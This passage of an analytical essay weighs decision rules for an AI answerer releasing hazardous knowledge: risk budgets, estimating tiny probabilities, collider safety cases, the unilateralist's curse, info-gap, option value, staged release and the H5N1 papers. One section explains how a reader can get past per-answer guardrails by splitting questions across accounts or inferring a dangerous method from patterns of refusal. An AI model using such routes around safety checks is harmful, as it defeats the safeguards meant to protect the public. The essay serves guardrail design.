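Taleb and colleagues restrict this rule to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning it can spread through a whole system. An analyst can often judge whether harm would spread without having to estimate its probability. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, because accidents stay local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants.

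Weitzman exempted genetically modified crops from his worry about fat tails because of evolution's long record with genetic variation. Taleb and colleagues object that natural variations arise locally, and harmful ones die out before they spread. But farmers plant engineered crops over huge areas at once, and by 2014 almost 90 per cent of US maize was genetically modified.

An answerer applying the test would distinguish a poison that kills the people near it from a pathogen that spreads between people. The answerer could weigh harms and benefits for the poison but would have to withhold a method for making a pathogen that might end civilisation. This distinction is useful, but the claim that ruin is inevitable holds only if people keep taking the risk and the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the chance of ever being ruined is only about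 2 per cent (own calculation).

The rule also gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They point to other ways of feeding people, such as using less maize for fuel. Someone deciding whether to release the only known defence against a pandemic would have no such alternative.

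### Dividing a risk budget

A more flexible approach is to set a maximum total chance of catastrophe for everything the answerer will ever release, then divide it among the answers. With a total of 1 per cent and equal shares, the limits per answer are as follows.

| Number of answers | Limit for each answer |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) |
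| 10 billion | 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) |

*Approximate figures (own calculation).*

These limits hold even if the risks are not independent, because the chance that at least one event happens is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If the risks all came from one flaw, the overall chance could be far below 1 per cent, and the limits would be stricter than necessary.

Giving every answer an equal share wastes most of the budget, since nearly all questions are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. If only 1 in 100,000 of the ten billion answers involved hazardous knowledge, each of those could carry a risk of one in ten million (own calculation). The answerer could also save the budget for the answers that do the most good. One method that saves 300,000 lives at a 1 per cent risk is better than ten methods that each save 5,000 lives at a 0.1 per cent risk. But unlike a simple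 harm limit, this requires estimating benefits. It also requires guessing what requests will come later, because if the answerer dealt with them in order of arrival, minor ones could use up the budget before an urgent one came in.

The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit of 1 per cent a year allows a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century (own calculation).

### Answers in combination, and what refusals reveal

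A limit on each answer can miss harm that arises only when somebody combines several answers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of each phase's chance, given that the earlier phases worked. Suppose an attack has five phases, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.032 per cent of the time. An answer that doubles the chance for one phase doubles the total chance. Five such answers, one for each phase, multiply it by 32, to just over 1 per cent (own calculation).

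The Scientist AI guardrail can take past questions into account when it estimates harm. This helps if the earlier answers are useless without the last one, because the last answer then causes a large jump in risk. But it does not help with the five-phase attack, where each answer doubles the risk left by the one before. A guardrail with a threshold slightly above doubling would allow all five answers, so stopping them would require a cumulative limit.

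A reader can also divide the questions among several accounts or AI systems. An answerer that counted everything it had told anyone would refuse the final piece to everyone, including people who knew none of the other pieces. The piece it refused would depend only on the order in which people asked.

Refusals can reveal information. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to make a compound and only one leads to a weapon. A reader who asks about groups of these ways, and notes which groups the answerer refuses to discuss, can find the dangerous one in ten questions. If the answerer also refused to discuss 99 harmless ways, chosen in advance, the reader could only narrow the list to 100, but everyone would lose the benefit of those 99 (own calculation).

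If refusing a question shows an attacker where to look, it raises the baseline in the guardrail's test for a single answer, so the answer appears to add less risk. The test therefore does not count this harm against refusing. The limit for the whole deployment does count it, because its baseline is a system that refuses every question, and those refusals reveal nothing.

### Can anyone estimate such small chances?

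A limit of 10⁻⁸ per answer is useful only if somebody can tell a risk of 10⁻⁸ from one of 10⁻⁶. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is so hard. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

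P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved an error in the model. The designers understood the physics but left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons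 instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because nearly every alternative is higher. They accept that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They also allow for the possibility that they are wrong themselves. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure was right, the overall estimate would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported one.

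If an answerer must keep the chance of catastrophe from each answer below 10⁻⁸, and its safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 1 in 100,000. Two independent safety arguments, each with the same chance of a flaw, would both fail once in a million cases, so the chance of catastrophe given that both fail could be as high as 1 per cent. But two guardrails trained on the same data may share mistakes. If a flaw in one meant a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in the other, the limit on the chance of catastrophe given that both fail would drop to 1 in 10,000 (own calculation).

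This does not make every recipe a threat to humanity. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, since nobody can completely rule it out. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. An answerer can reason the same way about most questions, but not about a method with a recognisable path to a weapon.

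### Lessons from the colliders

Particle physicists faced these problems around 1999, when some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars. One group calculated from this that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

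Kent multiplies that bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get up to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A more pessimistic bound from another group gives up to 60,000. Kent stresses that the true risk might be zero, but he argues that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the true risk equalled it.

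The group behind the 120-death bound also claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that their result does not support this. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ every ten years gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster over that period (own calculation).

Kent then compares the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaled up in proportion to the number of deaths, this implies a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone alive. Counting future generations over the remaining life of the Earth lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². Kent acknowledges that these limits leave out the benefits of an experiment, and that a discovery might save many lives. This omission matters more for an answerer than for a collider. For example, the benefit of an answer that would save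 300,000 people would far outweigh 120 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues add that the 2 × 10⁻⁸ bound rested on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far above the risk it was supposed to bound. The safety case did turn out to be flawed, because it treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety when observers on any planet would find that their planet had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected bound, below 10⁻¹² a year, was even lower, so the flaw had not concealed a larger risk.

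*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider also changed repeatedly. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A 2003 CERN report argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, but the following year a leading physicist questioned the theory behind that claim, and CERN commissioned another argument. Ord and colleagues rate the 2008 version more highly because it combines several lines of defence that partly make up for one another's failures.

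Johnson says this history does not show that the collider is dangerous. But all five members of its safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, and one prominent CERN physicist called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". An AI company that estimates the risks of its own answerer has a similar conflict of interest.

A decision has to be made even when the estimates are weak. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. An answerer can use such estimates for broad categories of question, where a tenfold error may not change the decision, but it cannot credibly distinguish individual answers with a risk of 10⁻⁸ from those with a risk of 10⁻⁹.

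### Limits on expected harm

A limit on expected harm applies to the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so it becomes stricter as the possible disaster gets worse. If an answerer accepted up to 6,000 expected deaths per answer, it could give the full answer when p was at or below 1 per cent and the partial answer when p was at or below 3.3 per cent. If p were 2 per cent, it would give the partial answer, which is worth 143,000 lives on average, whereas a simple 1 per cent ceiling on p would block both answers (own calculation). But a limit on expected harm leaves out the benefits, and it blocks every answer if the average loss is infinite.

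AI companies' current thresholds for dangerous capabilities are difficult to compare, so Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure. For each method of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI help, then add up the differences across all methods. They adjust the total by an exposure factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 if anyone can download the model.

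Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. If AI help raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, yearly damage rises from $100 million to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million. If restricting access cut exposure to a fifth, AI would add $40 million instead (own calculation from invented figures).

This method measures a model's effect over a year, including how many people use it to attack, so it handles repeated risks better than a limit on single answers does. Its inputs are hard to find, however. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in yearly damage worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and describe their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold. For AI systems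 that automate AI research, they drop expected harm and propose a threshold based on whether progress speeds up beyond its past trend.

A common limit would therefore be easier to set for frequent, recoverable losses such as cybercrime than for the rare catastrophes that make an answerer's choice difficult.

### Many answerers

Even if everyone deciding whether to release knowledge set a sensible limit on the chance of harm, the total risk would depend on all of their decisions together. Suppose ten AI systems independently judge the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. For that chance to be 10 per cent, each system's chance of wrongly releasing the method would have to be about 1 per cent (own calculation).

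*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes the general problem. When several well-meaning agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody takes the action more often than is best. The agent most likely to act is the one that most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

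The figure of 65 per cent holds if the systems make mistakes independently. If all ten had learned from the same data and made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10 per cent.

Harm limits based on added risk can make the problem worse. Suppose ten systems could each release the method, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent once any of them does. Each system expects a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will release it, so the baseline risk is already about 6 per cent. Releasing the method raises the risk to 10 per cent, which is allowed under a guardrail that blocks only actions that at least double the odds of catastrophe. All ten systems could follow this reasoning and release the method, although each would have withheld it if it had expected the others to do so (own calculation).

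In *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) propose as a remedy that agents give weight to what the rest of the group would do, and they consider three ways of doing this. Schubert (2022) lists group decisions, discussion before acting and a norm of deferring to others. If release required six of the ten systems to agree, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 65 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. Requiring all ten to agree would reduce it further, but if each system also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe method, only 35 per cent of safe methods would get through (own calculation). Both figures again assume independent mistakes.

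The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support their principle. People who act without general approval can also correct a group that is too cautious. If ten systems each had a 50 per cent chance of wrongly withholding a valuable cure, the chance that at least one would release it is 99.9 per cent (own calculation). This is a good reason not to give every answerer a veto over harmless knowledge. It is much weaker for a method that might produce a weapon, because no system can undo another's release, while a method wrongly withheld by one system can still be released by another.

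## Robust policies, staged release and the value of waiting

Under a harm limit, as under the other rules so far, an answerer chooses once from a fixed list of options. It can also change the list, by looking for a policy that does tolerably well whichever estimate of the danger is right or by putting off part of the decision until it knows more.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision-making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty, developed mainly at the RAND Corporation. A conventional analysis starts from the best available forecast and works out the best policy for it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe their method as running that analysis backward, starting from a policy and searching for the futures in which it fails. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) keeps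 the same aim of improving decisions without claiming to improve predictions.

Planners first list their goals, the policies open to them and the facts they cannot predict. A computer model then calculates how each policy performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. The planners use statistical software to look for conditions that the failures share. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions, run the new version through the same futures, and compare the failures it avoids with what it costs. They repeat this until they settle on a policy.

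RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where it cost at least 20 per cent more than expected, and the plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, but only in combination: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water. The failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if it was. The agency chose this adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, and that version failed in 25 futures.

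Most of the improvement therefore came from planning to change course. Nobody knows how likely each of the 200 futures is, so 25 failures among them do not imply a 12.5 per cent chance of failure.

The method can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion. An answerer could similarly ask what it would have to believe to withhold. With the original payoffs, it would have to believe that p is above 0.455, so people who disagree about whether p is 0.05 or 0.15 don't need to settle that disagreement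 to make the decision.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust strategies to a precautionary approach and to the strategy with the highest expected utility. Its test case is an imaginary town beside a clear lake. Development brings the town money but adds phosphorus to the water, and the lake turns murky if the phosphorus concentration passes an unknown threshold.

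*Lab 4* (2025), from the university course ENGS 199.20, sets out the model and reruns part of it. Each year the lake retains a fifth of its phosphorus and gains about 0.1 units from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Above the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 units a year. Without pollution from the town, a murky lake settles at a concentration of about 0.44. If the threshold is lower than that, stopping all pollution will not normally make the lake clear again (own calculation). The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution and loses 10 for every year the lake is murky.

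The town chooses how much pollution to allow at first, how fast to increase it, and how wide a safety margin to leave below its estimate of the threshold. It revises the estimate as it takes measurements. However, the measurements are accurate only when the lake is close to the threshold, so the town has to approach the threshold to find out where it is. In the model's formula, the typical error is 2.7 times its minimum at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold and 55 times its minimum at 0.2 (own calculation).

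Evidence from neighbouring lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Strategy A, the best choice if the town fully trusts this evidence, starts with pollution of 0.31 units a year. Strategy G starts at about 0.01 and keeps a much wider safety margin.

| True threshold | Value of Strategy A | Value of Strategy G | Regret from the worse choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
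| 0.9 | +15 | +7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |

*Results from ENGS 199.20's rerun, averaged over 100 simulations.*

The town loses 8 if it is too cautious and can lose 293 if it is not cautious enough. One rule that Lempert and Collins used weights each strategy's average regret if the town's evidence is sound against its average regret in the worst case, according to how much the town trusts that evidence. Under this rule and with the figures above, Strategy A is best only if the town puts the odds that its evidence is sound above 37 to 1 (own calculation). That number is only illustrative, because ENGS 199.20 could not fully reproduce the original results, estimated Strategy G's settings from a graph, and used a single threshold to represent each set of beliefs.

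The rule ranks strategies by expected utility when trust in the evidence is complete and by their worst case when there is no trust, so it selects the optimal strategy in the first case and the cautious strategy in the second. Between those extremes, a town with several strategies to choose from can find one that gives up a little of the best outcome and avoids most of the worst. Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness: trading some performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, doing well enough across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

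It is encouraging that the three definitions agree, but they do so in one model, where mistakes on one side lead to far larger losses than mistakes on the other. A robust policy is cautious only when recklessness can lead to much larger losses than caution. The invented example is less lopsided. With a best estimate of 5 per cent and a range from 3 to 43 per cent, the weighted-regret rule selects the full answer however little the answerer trusts its estimate. If both losses are ten times as large, the rule selects withholding unless the answerer puts the odds in favour of its estimate above 11 to 1 (own calculation).

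### The same procedure for a release policy

Suppose the answerer is unsure of both p and the number of people who would die if somebody misused the full answer. It combines five values of p (3, 10, 20, 30 and 43 per cent) with four death tolls (300,000, 600,000, 1.2 million and 2.4 million) to make 20 futures. The partial answer still causes 30 per cent as many deaths as the full answer. A policy fails in any future where it leads, on average, to over 50,000 more deaths than withholding.

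The full answer fails in six futures and the partial answer in three. The full answer fails only when the chance of misuse and the death toll are both high. It passes at a 10 per cent chance of misuse even if misuse would kill 2.4 million people, and at a 43 per cent chance if misuse would kill 300,000.

So the answerer adds to its list a confidential laboratory test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the method is benign or misusable. The test takes one period, and the delay reduces all later gains and losses by a tenth. The answerer releases the method only if the test indicates that it is benign.

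| Policy | Failures in 20 futures | Value at p = 0.03 and a toll of 600,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer now | 6 | +273 |
| Partial answer now | 3 | +140 |
| Test, then full answer | 1 | +206 |
| Test, then partial answer | 0 | +104 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

*Values in thousands of lives relative to withholding (own calculation).*

Testing before giving a full answer does better in both columns than giving a partial answer immediately, although the partial answer seemed the natural compromise. This advantage depends on the test's accuracy. If the test were right only 60 per cent of the time, the policy would fail in three futures, as many as the partial answer does (own calculation). The answerer should therefore check how accurate its test is before arguing further about p.

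A real analysis would include more unknowns, such as how many readers would pass the method on. It would also be too slow to repeat for every question, so an answerer would have to run it in advance for classes of knowledge.

### Good enough in every case

Failures can be counted only after someone defines them. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose the answerer accepts an option only if it is worth at least −50 at every p from 0.01 to 0.5. The full answer fails because it is worth −150 at p = 0.5. The partial answer is worth −15 there and passes, as does withholding. Of these two, the partial answer offers the greater benefit, because it would save 150,000 lives if the method is benign and withholding would save none (own calculation).

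Applying maximin over the same range would mean withholding, to avoid the loss of 15. The acceptability test allows that loss because the gain could be as high as 147 at the other end of the range (own calculation).

Any floor from −15 down to just above −150 gives the same result. The top of the range for p matters more, since the full answer passes if p cannot exceed 0.389 (own calculation). An answerer relying on the historical records, whose range ends at 0.43, would still narrowly reject the full answer.

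A looser test counts the share of futures in which an option does well enough. The count depends on which futures the analyst chooses, and that choice implicitly assigns probabilities. Suppose an option does well enough if its expected value is within 50 of the best option's. If the values of p are spaced evenly from 0.01 to 0.5, the full answer passes in 70 per cent of futures and the partial answer in 66 per cent. If they are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2, the figures become 91 and 27 per cent (own calculation). The full answer fails when p is above 0.351 with either spacing, so the conditions for failure are a sounder result to report than the count.

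### How wrong the estimate can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, which starts from a best estimate instead of a fixed range. Its central question, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, is how wrong data and models can be while an action still gives an adequate result. An option's robustness is how far the estimate can be off, in either direction, before the option fails to meet a required payoff.

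Suppose the answerer's best estimate of p is 0.1 and it requires a payoff of at least 50. The full answer meets this requirement up to p = 0.278, so its robustness is 0.178. The partial answer meets it up to p = 0.303, so its robustness is 0.203, and info-gap analysis favours it. If the answerer requires at least 100, the analysis favours the full answer.

| Required payoff | Full answer | Partial answer | Withholding | Favoured |
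|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.355 | 0.9 | Withholding |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.203 | fails | Partial answer |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.052 | fails | Full answer |
| 210 | 0 | fails | fails | Full answer, with no margin |

*Robustness to errors in an estimate of p = 0.1 (own calculation).*

The last row illustrates a point that Ben-Haim stresses. The full answer is worth 210 if the estimate is exactly right, so an answerer that requires 210 has no protection if misuse is more likely than estimated. An answerer that requires less can tolerate some error. The theory also has an optimistic counterpart, "opportuneness", the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. A windfall of 250 would require p to be 0.044 lower than the estimate under the full answer, and is impossible under the partial answer (own calculation).

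The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap analysis, argues in *Review 2-2022* (2022) that the theory examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate that, under deep uncertainty, may be little better than a guess. The search stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory, Review # 34* (2011) quotes a report for Britain's Environment Agency that relays the same doubt and calls the reliance on one starting description paradoxical.

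This objection matters little in the table above, because both answers get steadily worse as p rises. Moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 0.05 to the robustness of each answer that passes and leaves their order unchanged. The objection matters much more when the death toll is unknown. Suppose p is known to be 0.2, the best estimate of the full answer's toll is 600,000, and the answerer requires a payoff of at least 100. The full answer passes until the toll reaches 700,000, while the partial answer fails even at the estimate. Info-gap analysis therefore selects the full answer, and would do so whether the worst possible toll was 1 million or 8 billion (own calculation). It ignores the largest possible tolls, which matter most when the distribution has a fat tail.

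Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is maximin under another name. Maximin reproduces info-gap's choice if each option is scored by the size of an error, the score is treated as worthless when the option fails anywhere within that error, and the option with the best guaranteed score is picked. Ben-Haim replies that info-gap, unlike maximin, does not need a worst case. If the possible harm has no limit, every risky option has an infinitely bad worst case, but the answerer can still ask how much error each option tolerates. Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso (2010) go further and propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice where probabilities have no clear meaning.

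Sniedovich seems to be right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right that his question differs from Wald's. Neither point makes a poor estimate more reliable. An answerer can best use info-gap to check a decision made in another way, because it shows how wrong the estimate of p would have to be before the decision became unacceptable.

### Futures nobody has listed

Simulating more futures does not help with a danger that is missing from the model. If the model leaves out epidemics, a million runs with different values of p and the death toll will never produce one.

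*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list for advanced AI. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Records cover only the first kind. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision makers would combine the results, and the groups would begin again. Each round would move some events from the third kind to the second.

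The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, given the amount of material and the wind direction.

The model treats catastrophes as random arrivals, each with its own random loss. The average yearly loss is then the sum, over all kinds of event, of each kind's yearly rate multiplied by its average loss. Suppose the records contain accidents that kill 10,000 people once every 50 years, while an attack that nobody has yet carried out would kill 2 million people once every 1,000 years. An estimate from the records alone would be 200 deaths a year, but the true average is 2,200 (own calculation from invented figures). Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the cost of the work, their process produces better estimates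 than history alone.

They recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. This seems wise, because a vivid story can feel more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. Pricing the story separately may also reduce exaggerated fears, which they count as a benefit.

The process cannot show how many catastrophes nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it does not remove deep ambiguity. It could also bias an answerer towards withholding knowledge if the writers describe only disasters that follow from release.

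### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that when new information is on the way, an analysis based only on average payoffs overstates the value of the irreversible choice. Building now gives up the chance to use that information. The value of keeping this chance is called option value.

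Releasing knowledge is irreversible, but an answerer that waits can still release it later. Let p be the probability that the method is misusable, G the gain from a full answer if it is benign, L the loss if it is misusable, and δ the share of the value that remains after one period of delay. Releasing now has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. If the answerer learns during the delay whether the method is misusable, it can release the method only if it is benign, so waiting is worth δ(1 − p)G.

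With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the full answer is worth 120 now and waiting is worth 216. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 0.9 × 120, or 108. Delay therefore reduces the value by 12, the information adds 108, and the net gain from waiting is 96 (own calculation).

Waiting is better than releasing now whenever pL is greater than (1 − δ)(1 − p)G, that is, when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the expected benefit given up by delaying. In the example, this holds for any p above 0.048 (own calculation). Without the chance to learn, the full answer had the highest expected value up to p = 0.263. An answerer that ignores the option to wait therefore releases too soon when p is between 0.048 and 0.263.

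It is generous to assume perfect information. If a test is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 600), or 151. A favourable result lowers the chance of misuse from 20 to about 6 per cent, and the answerer gives the full answer. An unfavourable result raises it to 50 per cent, and the answerer withholds the answer. Waiting for this test is worthwhile only if p is above 0.146. At p = 0.2, a test that was right less than 59 per cent of the time would be worthless, because the answerer would give the full answer whatever the result (own calculation).

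The prospect of learning does not always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) describe two opposing effects on a society deciding how much to spend on preventing a risk. Expecting better information is a reason to postpone sacrifices until people know how serious the risk is, but a society that delays prevention faces more risk later. The case for waiting is stronger for an answerer, because withholding is both the preventive choice and the reversible one. This no longer holds if withholding also does permanent damage.

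### When waiting fails

Waiting has no value if the answerer learns nothing while waiting. At p = 0.2, it only lowers the value from 120 to 108. The town by the lake had this difficulty because its measurements improved only as it approached the threshold, and some facts about misuse may likewise emerge only after release. If the answerer has a fixed chance of learning the truth in each period and can wait indefinitely, that chance must be at least 1 in 9 for waiting to beat an immediate full answer (own calculation).

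Another system may release the method during the delay. Suppose that this would have the same effects as the answerer's own release one period late. Waiting for perfect information is then still better than releasing now unless the chance of a rival release is above 89 per cent, or above 72 per cent with the 80 per cent test (own calculation). Competition is therefore a weaker reason to release now than one might expect, provided that the rival's release is no worse than the answerer's own.

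The most serious problem with waiting is that people can die during the delay. In the example, one period of waiting leads to 30,000 deaths if the method is benign, and the loss may be far greater during an epidemic. At p = 0.2, waiting for the truth is no longer worthwhile if the delay destroys more than half of the benefit, and the threshold for the 80 per cent test is 29 per cent (own calculation).

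Short delays also add up. At a discount factor of 0.9 per period, a delay of ten periods loses about 65 per cent of the benefit (own calculation). An answerer that always wants one more test withholds the knowledge permanently without having decided to. It should set a date for the decision or specify in advance which finding would settle it.

### Releasing in stages

If the answerer can learn only by releasing something, it can use staged release, which means first giving out part of the knowledge, or giving it to a few people, and extending the release only if nothing goes wrong.

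The answerer could give the partial answer now, learn from the results whether the method is misusable, and give the rest one period later if it is benign. If the method is benign, the partial answer is worth 150 and the rest adds 135. If it is misusable, the partial answer loses 180 and the answerer releases nothing more. At p = 0.2, this plan is worth 192, compared with 120 for an immediate full answer and 108 for waiting without learning (own calculation). Waiting would be worth 216 if a laboratory test could show whether the method is misusable without any release, so an answerer with such a test should use it before releasing anything.

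The stages can also differ in audience. In the earlier case of 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the answerer could first give the full answer to a few hospitals that it trusts not to misuse it. A leak in the first period makes the method public at once. If there is no leak, the answerer learns the truth and then either tells everyone or stops.

| Hospitals told first | Chance of a leak | Value at p = 0.2 |
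|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | +207 |
| 100 | 63% | +156 |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | +120 |

*Values in thousands of lives relative to withholding (own calculation).*

As a leak becomes more likely, the value of staged release falls towards that of telling everyone immediately. The first stage should therefore be only as large as the answerer needs in order to learn.

But results from a small, trusted group may mislead the answerer about the risk of misuse. Careful hospitals can find out whether the method works and how many patients it helps, and their experts may notice a route to a weapon. They cannot show what strangers would do with the method, because the answerer chose them for being trustworthy. Even if the first readers resembled the public, finding no misuse among ten of them would be compatible with a misuse rate as high as 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that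 fewer than 1 in 100,000 readers would misuse the method, the answerer would need to find no misuse among about 300,000 readers (own calculation), and a method shared that widely would hardly be secret.

Staged release therefore works well for faults that appear often and early, but badly for a rare catastrophe that takes years to prepare. The answerer would have to keep the first stage going for years to learn anything, and the knowledge could leak during that time. If each of ten hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the method in each period, the chance of a leak over ten periods is 63 per cent, the same as for a hundred hospitals in one period (own calculation).

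## How institutions and AI companies have decided on hazardous knowledge

Governments, journals and AI companies have had to choose whether to release, trim or withhold findings, usually without an agreed probability of misuse. A well-documented case began in autumn 2011, when two teams submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research.

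Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals. The results suggested that a few genetic changes might be enough, but included no estimate of how likely those changes were in nature. The chance of misuse was just as uncertain. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

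### The H5N1 papers

The journals *Science* and *Nature* recognised the danger before publication, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of a risk of misuse.

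The board could recommend full publication, no publication, or publication without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended leaving out the details. Its members explained their decision in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Without estimating a probability, they judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication, and they cited a duty to do no harm.

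This first decision most resembles the precautionary rule that requires safeguards or withdrawal. Minimax regret would also favour a partial answer in the invented example, but it doesn't include a special duty to do no harm.

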